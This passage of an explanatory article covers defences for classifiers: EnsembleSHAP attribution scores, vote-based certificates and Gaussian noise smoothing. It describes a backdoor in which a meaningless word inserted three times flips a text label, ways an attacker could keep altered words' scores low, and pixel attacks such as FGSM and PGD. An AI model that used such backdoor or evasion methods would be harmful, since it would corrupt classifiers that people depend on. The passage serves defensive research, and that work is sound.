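|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92% | 2.5 | 84% |
| IMDb | 56% | 14.3 | 29% |
| AG News | 87.5% | 11.0 | 53% |

The low share for IMDb is partly unavoidable, since a list of ten cannot hold 14 words. Shapley values did about as well on SST-2 and AG News and slightly worse on IMDb, at 24%. But they were computed for the base classifier, because computing them for the vote would have taken far more runs. The difference was larger for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker had altered the training data so that inserting a meaningless word three times would change the label. On IMDb, EnsembleSHAP's top ten included 93% of the inserted words, compared with 61% for Shapley values.

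Neither attack was designed to keep the altered words' scores low. According to the paper, an attacker could do so by altering the features with the lowest initial scores for the false label. The guarantee covers such an attack, but the experiments do not show how well the scores would identify altered words beyond the guaranteed number.

EnsembleSHAP adds little computation to voting. The scores took about 0.03 seconds per text and the certificate less than 0.4 seconds, because both reuse votes that the defender has already collected. Collecting those votes takes 1,000 runs of the base classifier for an ordinary text prediction and 10,000 for the certificates.

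### Small changes to every pixel

An attack such as FGSM alters every pixel, so every subset contains altered features and the voting guarantee no longer applies. Hiding most of the pixels may not help, because it removes genuine evidence along with the attacker's changes, as in the masking detector. In a linear model, a random tenth of the pixels retains on average a tenth of the genuine evidence and a tenth of the attacker's effect, so the average subset still favours the false label.

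Real networks may do better, because training on incomplete images changes what they learn. Hosseini and colleagues found that hiding random pixels made networks more robust to PGD under L2 and L∞ limits. But they offered no guarantee, and their attack averaged gradients over only ten random subsets at each step. An attacker who used more might find changes that work on most subsets.

A defender can get a guarantee against small changes by voting over copies with random noise instead of copies with missing pixels. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.32. An attack that shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by the usual 8/255 has an L2 norm of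 1.74, more than five times the limit.

A defender also cannot simply add this guarantee to the one for missing features. Delattre and colleagues show that an attacker can change the label by altering both a few words and the pixels of an accompanying image, even while staying within the limit for each. They derive a joint guarantee that allows a smaller change to the image as the attacker alters more words.
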